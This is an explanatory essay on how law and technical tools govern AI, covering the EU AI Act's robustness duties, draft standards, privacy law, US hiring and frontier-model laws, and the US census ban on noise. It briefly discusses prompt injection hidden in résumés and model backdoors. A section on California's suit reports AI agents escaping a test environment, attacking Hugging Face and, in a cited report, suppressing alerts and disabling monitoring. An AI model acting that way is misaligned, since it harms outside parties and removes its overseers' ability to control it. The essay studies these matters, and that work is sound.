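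The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons were that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities.

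These duties don't apply to a system already in use on the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. If the company launches the screener in the summer of 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to meet them, though privacy and discrimination law still apply. This gives the company a reason to put off improvements that would need a redesign. The provision does not mention retraining, so the company can't be sure whether training a new version on newer applications would count as a significant design change.

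The provider also assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### From Article 15 to a list of tasks

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life. Machine learning researchers treat resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but Article 15 puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and its paragraph on robustness deals with errors and faults. A company that gave its engineers only that paragraph might therefore test the screener on badly scanned résumés and never try a hidden command. Nolte and colleagues try to connect the legal terms with the research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the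 EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The table turns the Article's main terms into work for the company.

| Term in Article 15 | Task for the résumé company | What the Article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Convert PDFs to images, attack and retrain the model, measure the attack success rate | The highest acceptable rate |
| Data poisoning | Run the same conversion on old applications, control who can add records | How many poisoned records the model must withstand |
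| Model poisoning | Check where the downloaded model came from, test it for hidden triggers | How far the company may trust its supplier |
| Confidentiality attacks | Consider differential privacy, test for membership inference and extraction | Any value of ε |
| Feedback loops | Avoid retraining only on applicants whom the screener itself put forward | How much bias may remain |

The last of these applies to systems that continue to learn after launch.

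The Article requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but it requires resilience against attacks without that qualification. Read literally, the second requirement is impossible to meet, since attackers can still fool the best CIFAR-10 classifier on about a quarter of test images. However, the next sentence requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which lets a provider weigh the harm an attack could do. The résumé company could therefore defend a 2% attack success rate, since one undeserved interview does little harm.

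The Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the method used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the provider must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested. A retailer that buys the screener should therefore receive some account of the attack tests, but the Act doesn't prescribe the attacks, the number of attempts or the attacker's knowledge. Those choices can move a result from 2% to 96%, as they did for MetaSecAlign.

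### How standards are meant to fill the gaps

The Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, checks the finished text against the law, and lists it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a *presumption of conformity*, so an authority has to show that the system breaks the rule. The Commission's *General FAQ* names ten subjects on which it has requested standards, including robustness, cybersecurity and the quality of datasets.

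So far the Commission has listed one of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, which gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work. Following this standard gives a company no presumption that its model resists attacks. In July 2026 the standards on cybersecurity, bias, datasets and risk management were still drafts, as Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) shows.

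The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is the one that matters most for adversarial training. Its contents list sets out a sequence of work:

1. Describe the system, its users and what needs protection.
2. Identify its weaknesses and the threats to it, and decide which risks are relevant.
3. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack.
4. Test them, with stated assumptions about what the attacker knows.
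5. Compare the results with acceptance criteria, and document everything.

The draft's definitions settle some questions that Article 15 leaves open. A hidden command in a résumé counts as an attack, even though the applicant is entitled to submit the document, because the draft classes prompt injection through documents as an attack. An invisible list of skills is harder to classify. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", and 300 added words are not small, but its broader term *model evasion* would probably cover the list. The draft also includes membership inference among confidentiality attacks, so a provider following it would have to consider the leak that differential privacy limits.

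The draft also promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. The clause on these criteria starts on the same page as four other headings, so it is probably too short to set a maximum attack success rate for each kind of system. The draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are immature, but two providers could both follow the standard and end up with very different protection.

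The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to listing. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could take legal effect around April 2027, nearly eight months before the duties start for the résumé company. CEN and CENELEC have saved time by letting drafts skip the final vote if the first consultation goes well. They then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*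 (2026)).

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Some data needed for a bias audit is hard to use lawfully, because EU law restricts *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion. Sex is not a special category, so the company can check the impact ratio for women under the ordinary rules. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that only use a high-risk system, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

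To use the data, the company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, restrict and record access, use up-to-date privacy protections, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Two of the conditions make auditing harder. No other party may receive or access the data, which seems to rule out handing the file to an outside auditor. The auditor could write a program for the company to run on its own computers and receive only the totals, but would have to trust the company to run it on the real data. The duty to delete the data makes it difficult to repeat the audit on the same applicants later. The company should keep the totals for each group, and may have to collect sensitive data from new applicants for a later audit.

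For the newly added companies, Article 4a is only a permission. It creates no duty to look for bias.

### Testing duties for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks. The strictest apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission could start enforcing them a year later (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

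Article 55 requires adversarial testing, which is different from adversarial training. A developer could satisfy the article by attacking its model, recording the results and blocking the attacks with a filter, without training the model against any of them.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess four named risks (help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation), and state in advance what level of each risk it would accept. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and filtering inputs and outputs. Developers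 can build safeguards into the model or add them later, but either kind should withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning.

Each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk, so the code is closer to a binding plan than to a required result. It is also voluntary and, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Its rules on responsibility have needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk among a developer's staff.

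### A ban that depends on technical safeguards

Another rule in the Digital Omnibus comes much closer to requiring a result. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for the purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this.

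The introduction to the law lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and content filters. Developers may choose any mix, but the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification. For an open-weight image model, a filter that users can switch off by deleting a line of code would probably fail this test. It is less clear whether a short fine-tuning run counts as a significant modification, but a developer that had kept the material out of its training data would have a stronger case that it had complied either way.

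### Data protection by design

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in place. Article 25 of the GDPR requires an organisation that decides how to use personal data to build in appropriate safeguards, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. The organisation may take into account the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. The Article gives pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as an example of a method and data minimisation as an example of an aim.

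The résumé company's plan to delete unnecessary details before fine-tuning serves minimisation. Whether Article 25 also requires differential privacy is a matter of judgement. Free software for it exists, so it is hard to call the method unavailable, but the method can reduce accuracy, especially for small groups. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained in its guidelines on Article 25 that the law requires no particular measure, but an organisation must be able to show that the measures it chose work. A company that had tested differential privacy and recorded the loss of accuracy could defend a decision not to use it much better than one that had never tested it.

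### Would a given ε make a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If the résumé company's model were anonymous, the company could sell the weights without passing on anyone's personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it contains only numbers. For a model to be anonymous, there must be only an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

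The Opinion mentions differential privacy as one relevant technique but gives no value of ε. It also mentions careful choice of data, limits on outputs, documentation, and tests against attacks such as membership inference and extraction.

Suppose the company keeps only each applicant's latest application, so that its guarantee of ε = 1.4 and δ = 0.000001 covers everything in the fine-tuning data that one applicant submitted. An application contains a phone number that an outsider would have a one in ten million chance of guessing. With the trained model, the chance is at most

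e^1.4 · 0.0000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000014,

or about 1.4 in a million. That looks insignificant by any ordinary standard. With ε = 8, the limit would be about three in 10,000, which is harder to dismiss when the model has learned from 100,000 people.

Membership is harder to assess. If an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a worker applied, a model with ε = 1.4 could raise that to about 80%. If the employer starts with a suspicion of one in a thousand, the model could raise it to at most about 0.4%. The same ε can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on what the attacker already suspects. These are worst-case limits, but the Opinion's test concerns the means likely to be used, so a regulator might still accept the model if good attacks on it had failed.

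A model with a small ε can also fail to be anonymous if the guarantee covers too little. The company's guarantee leaves out the downloaded model's pretraining data, and VaultGemma's protects sequences of text, while the Opinion concerns people. So no ε is enough by itself. An ε of about 1 for each person, covering all the training data and backed by failed attacks on the model, would be strong evidence, but few language models could offer that today.

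### A measurement in New York City and plans in two states

American laws on AI differ in the kind of duty they impose. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a measurement, in the form of a bias audit. California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act, which apply to developers of the most powerful models, mainly require plans and reports.

| | Local Law 144 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
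| Main targets | Employers using automated hiring tools | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Similar large developers |
| Main duty | Yearly bias audit with published ratios | Published safety framework, and a report with each new model | Published safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
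| Required safety result | None | None | None |
| Status | Enforced since July 2023 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires the developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover how the developer reduces that risk and uses outside evaluators. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law does not set a maximum acceptable attack success rate or require an outside audit.

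New York came closer to requiring a safety outcome. The RAISE bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's approach.

A published plan has some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or making a false statement about catastrophic risk. But this rewards vague promises, because it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "robust safeguards" than a commitment to keep jailbreaks below 1% in a specified test.

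## Whether technical tools can replace legal rules

The laws described so far let developers choose their own methods and often their own limits. If engineers already make most of the decisions, good tools might seem able to make AI safe without legal rules.

### The case for substitution

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that law is one of four things that regulate what people do, along with social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way things are built. A government that wants drivers to wear seat belts can fine those who don't, run a publicity campaign, get insurers to offer discounts, or require cars that won't start until the belt is fastened. On a computer the architecture is code, which can prevent acts that a law can only punish.

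Anyone who wants built-in safety to replace legal rules can claim four advantages for it:

- It acts before the harm. A court can fine a company that leaks someone's medical history, but it can't make anyone forget it.
- It applies to everyone in the same way, whether or not an official takes a complaint seriously.
- It crosses borders. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is the same in Nairobi as in New York, while Local Law 144 covers only employers in one city.
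- It changes faster. Anthropic had a new jailbreak classifier running within weeks, while the EU put off most of its high-risk duties by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late.

Treating every record the same way does not necessarily affect all groups equally. DP-SGD applies the same clipping limit and the same noise to every record, but small groups still lose more accuracy than large ones.

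Lessig thought that because code regulates people, they should ask who writes it and whether voters can hold those writers to account. He did not conclude that code should replace law.

Recent proposals mostly replace detailed public rules with private rule-makers, not with software alone. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed *regulatory markets*, in which the government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators whose methods achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes voluntary certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. The law would protect certified developers from lawsuits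 over customers' misuse of their models.

A private regulator could require companies to test for a new attack a week after its publication, which no legislature could do. But companies that choose their own regulator will tend to prefer a lenient one, so officials need enough expertise to tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. Both plans also need a law. Hadfield and Clark's plan needs one to make companies join, and Ball's needs one to reward companies with protection from lawsuits, which only the law can provide.

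### Four objections and their replies

Somebody has to choose a tool's settings, such as the ε (the limit on privacy loss) that job applicants should have to accept. A law can set that number, or decide who sets it and whom they must consult first, which software cannot do. Current laws often leave such numbers unspecified. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, gives no maximum attack success rate, so an engineer still has to pick one. People who would replace legal rules with technical tools can fairly criticise current laws for this, since a published ε is at least easier to criticise than the word "appropriate".

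Adoption is also voluntary unless a law requires it. Customers and insurers can insist on protection, but this works when the customer would suffer the harm. A retailer that buys the résumé screener loses money if hidden commands get unqualified people interviews, so it has a reason to ask for attack tests. It loses very little if the model reveals who applied for a job, and the applicants have no part in the sale. Public bodies don't reliably volunteer information either. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, has criticised New York City for leaving its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest yearly report documented a record number of tools.

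A third objection is that a tool covers only what somebody specified. Adversarial training against perturbations of one size gives much less protection against perturbations twice as large, and differential privacy protects only the chosen unit, such as a record or a person. Statutes can be just as narrow. Local Law 144, for example, requires figures for sex and race but not for age or disability. But the law also has general standards, such as a ban on "unfair" business practices, which a court can apply to practices nobody foresaw. Nobody knows in advance exactly what such a standard forbids, so a developer can't test for unfairness in that sense the way it can measure robust accuracy.

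Finally, technical tools don't compensate people who are harmed when the tools fail. If a bug makes the résumé company's noise too weak and an applicant's employer finds out and dismisses her, the software provides no remedy. Most people would rather avoid a harm than receive money for it, and many victims of a privacy leak never learn where it came from, as defenders of tools can point out. But the threat of having to pay compensation also gives companies a reason to check their code, so removing the remedy could weaken prevention too. Ball's plan carries this risk, since someone hurt by a customer's misuse of a certified model could still sue the customer, but the customer may have no money.

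### The ban on noise in US official statistics

The US government recently took a technical tool away and left the law behind it in place. Federal law makes it a crime for Census Bureau staff to publish data in a form that identifies the person who supplied it. For the 2020 census, the Bureau used differential privacy to meet this duty. It had turned to the method after its own researchers rebuilt individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census, matched them with commercial data, and correctly identified about 17% of the population. (The demographer Steven Ruggles and others replied that chance could explain much of the reconstruction.)

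On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce signed Order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It bans "noise infusion", the addition of random values to data, in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead use *coarsening*, publishing less detail by rounding figures or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order gives accurate and objective information as the Department of Commerce's primary objective, but it offers no evidence that noise had made any particular statistic misleading. Under its terms, it must not be read to conflict with any statute, so the duty of confidentiality remains.

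The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. The ban covers not only differential privacy but also synthetic data and *swapping*, an older method in which the Bureau exchanges details between similar records. The Bureau calls the order a positive shift but acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups.

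The Department has a reasonable point. If a town has 17 residents in some group and the table gives 14, a reader can't tell that the number is wrong, but can see that a missing or rounded number is incomplete. The formal privacy guarantee for the 2020 census was also so loose that it assured the public of very little protection in return for the altered figures, though the noise may have stopped real attacks.

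Still, coarse figures can be less accurate than figures with random noise added. Suppose 100 villages each have four residents from a certain group. Rounded to the nearest ten, each village's figure is zero, so the figures add up to zero instead of 400. Random noise with a typical size of three would make each village's figure unreliable too, but the errors would largely cancel and the total would be about 400, give or take 30. The Bureau could publish the correct total separately, but it can't do this for every combination of villages that somebody may need. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) argues that modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding.

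Coarsening may not keep the data confidential either. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, makes this argument in a post that other researchers co-signed (Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, builds on an example by Nathan Goldschlag). A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide each company's workforce, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two companies. Here is a version with invented numbers:

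| Published total | Companies included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| North Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 17 |
| South Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 28 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 32 |
| Publicly owned companies | North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler | 20 |

Adding the last two totals gives 52. That counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees, and the other three numbers follow.

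The Bureau could prevent this by withholding one of the totals, but it would have to search all its tables for such combinations, and users would lose every figure it withheld. If it instead added noise with a typical size of five to each total, the same calculation would give the brewery's workforce only to within about four. But each published total would be wrong by about five, which matters a good deal in a county this small.

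Dwork and her co-signers also call the order political and allege that the Department skipped procedures the law requires. They quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship even if the census asked about it. The quotation is better evidence of what the group wanted than of why the Department acted.

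The effects so far are mostly delays and plans. On 4 August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, a yearly survey that many local governments rely on. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organisations, blamed the order. The Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled the results for 29 October. It expects to move the survey fully to permitted methods by 2029 and to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Officials conceded in August that they would be unable to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Rural areas are likely to lose the most. APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people each.

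One exception is that outside researchers who use the Bureau's confidential data can still protect their own results with noise. Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the Department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

One official could remove the tool by signing an order, while only Congress could repeal the confidentiality law. A company's managers can abandon differential privacy just as easily. But they can't withdraw it from a model they have already released, just as the Department's order doesn't change the 2020 tables. Published results stay protected permanently, but someone has to choose that protection again for each new product.

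### What happened to New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 tried the opposite arrangement, requiring people by law to use a tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers about five months after the law took effect. They checked 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits (about 5%) and 13 notices telling applicants about the software (about 3%).

The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have sent its notices by email, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it. It may also have done an audit and illegally withheld it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. They could count the employers that had visibly complied but couldn't determine how many others had failed to comply.

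The law's definition makes this worse. It covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies if a retailer gives the résumé screener's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work test 30% each. If the retailer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, the law no longer applies, even though the same model may still help reject many of the same people. Lawyers interviewed for ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* described clients who put audits aside because people had enough influence on their decisions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers stopped using the tools.

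Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools treat people fairly, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to disclose it. The highest fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 (report 2024-N-6). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. DLA Piper gives this count, as do Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt add that the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence,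 data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. None of the violations has been proved, and one company may account for several.

The complaints system worked badly too. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

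The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to look into why complaints are so rare, to search routinely for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. Applicants usually can't know whether the law covers the software that rejected them, so complaints would likely be rare even if many employers were breaking the law.

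### Compliance that is only symbolic

Even an employer that publishes an audit may not have changed anything. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman similarly argued that companies respond to privacy laws with training sessions, audits and paper trails, which regulators and courts then mistake for real protection. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had earlier found this pattern in job discrimination law, where employers adopted written policies and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment. Waldman also warned that some companies buy compliance software built on its designers' own narrow reading of the law.

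All three tools can become symbols of this kind. A company could advertise differential privacy with a guarantee so loose that it rules out almost nothing, or report a low attack success rate against last year's jailbreaks. Local Law 144 is open to the same problem because it sets no minimum impact ratio.

Technical claims have one advantage over training sessions because outsiders can sometimes prove them false, as Tramèr and his colleagues did with the privacy claim for Backpropagation Clipping. A required technical test could therefore make symbolic compliance harder, provided someone outside the company can repeat it and a bad result has consequences. Applicants in New York did not have the data to repeat the audits, and the law there gave them no right to sue.

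### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI concerns what the law can do after technical measures have failed. It is undisputed that in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

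The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on 16 November, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Neither was written for AI, and California's nuisance provisions date from 1872. General laws can therefore sometimes deal with a new technology without new legislation.

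The following are still only allegations:

- OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and that the test environment had flaws.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, although it used them in its public models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.
- It misled its customers and the public about its safeguards and monitoring.
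- It lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The Attorney General says OpenAI itself admitted the figure of 80 to his office. The reason for removing the safeguards may have been innocent, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. To decide whether the removal was reasonable, the court would have to examine how well OpenAI had isolated the tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

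The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any resulting profits, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, but $5 billion if a misleading statement counted once against each defendant for every one of a million customers.

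An order could matter more than the money because it could require better isolation or monitoring, and OpenAI could not quietly drop these measures later, as it could if it had adopted them voluntarily. The Attorney General can also demand documents, although he complains that OpenAI has so far supplied little beyond public material and redacted messages.

But the suit came four months after the attack and can't undo it. Civil penalties would go to the government, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses. If the Attorney General wins, the judge will have to decide which technical measures are adequate, and engineers disagree about that.

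### Whether law can work without the tools

Technical tools and law may depend on each other equally. A ban on revealing personal data has little effect if nobody can find out whether a model reveals it. To apply the European test for an anonymous model, a regulator needs someone who can run membership inference and extraction attacks. To judge whether a hiring tool discriminates, the regulator needs selection rates for each group. New York City's reviewers missed most of the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff found, and they had made little use of the technical experts in another city department.

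Legal enforcement does not always need technical tools. Courts and agencies dealt with job discrimination for decades before anyone wrote Fairlearn or Aequitas, using personnel records, witnesses and simple arithmetic. California's figure of 80 incidents came from an investigation by lawyers, not from an attack on a model. Technical tests are best at showing how a model behaves, while documents and testimony can show what a company knew and whether it lied. The complaint against OpenAI depends on both kinds of evidence.

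A monitoring tool can also fail in ways that are discovered only through another source. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The Attorney General also cites a report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A law that relied entirely on such a monitor's output would have failed in the same way.

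### Who should decide what

The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) proposes that, for official statistics, accountable policymakers should settle the questions of value: how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable, and how much accuracy to give up to protect it. Statisticians would then choose the method that achieves this balance with the least damage. The American Statistical Association takes a similar view, calling the size of the privacy budget "both a policy and social question".

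The same division could work for AI models, with two more jobs added for checking and for remedies.

| Decision | Who would make it | For the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms the rules cover | Legislators | Whether to protect the fact that someone applied |
| What level is acceptable | A regulator, after public consultation | The highest ε per applicant, the lowest impact ratio |
| How to reach that level | The developer's engineers | Batch size, clipping norm, choice of attacks |
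| Whether the developer reached it | An auditor with enough access | Checking the training log, repeating the attacks |
| What follows if it didn't | Regulators and courts | Orders, penalties, compensation |

People disagree about nearly every row of the table. Hadfield and Clark would have public officials set the targets and private regulators do much of the work of turning them into requirements. Ball would go further and let developers decide whether to take part. Waldman's research gives reason for caution about the third row, because engineers and software vendors who interpret a vague law can end up deciding what it means.

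The census order has produced the sharpest dispute. The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand, but thinks it is best read as a policy choice about how far officials may alter published figures. It concedes that the line between policy and method is unclear, since the law also makes statistical agencies responsible for choosing their methods. APDU rejects this reading, accepting that officials may put accuracy first but arguing that the order restricts methods without ensuring accuracy. APDU has the better argument. The order forbids using noise to change a city's population figure by one person but allows rounding the same figure to the nearest thousand, so it regulates the method rather than the size of the error. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, adds that taking a tool away doesn't remove the trade-off between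 privacy and useful data.

Officials can write a technical limit badly even when they decide only questions of value. Suppose a regulator had capped ε at 2 in 2015. The résumé company's original training plan would have broken the rule until the moments accountant was introduced the next year, and would then have complied with no change in the risk to applicants. A legal limit on ε therefore has to name the privacy unit, the value of δ and the accounting method, and someone has to revise it when the mathematics improves.
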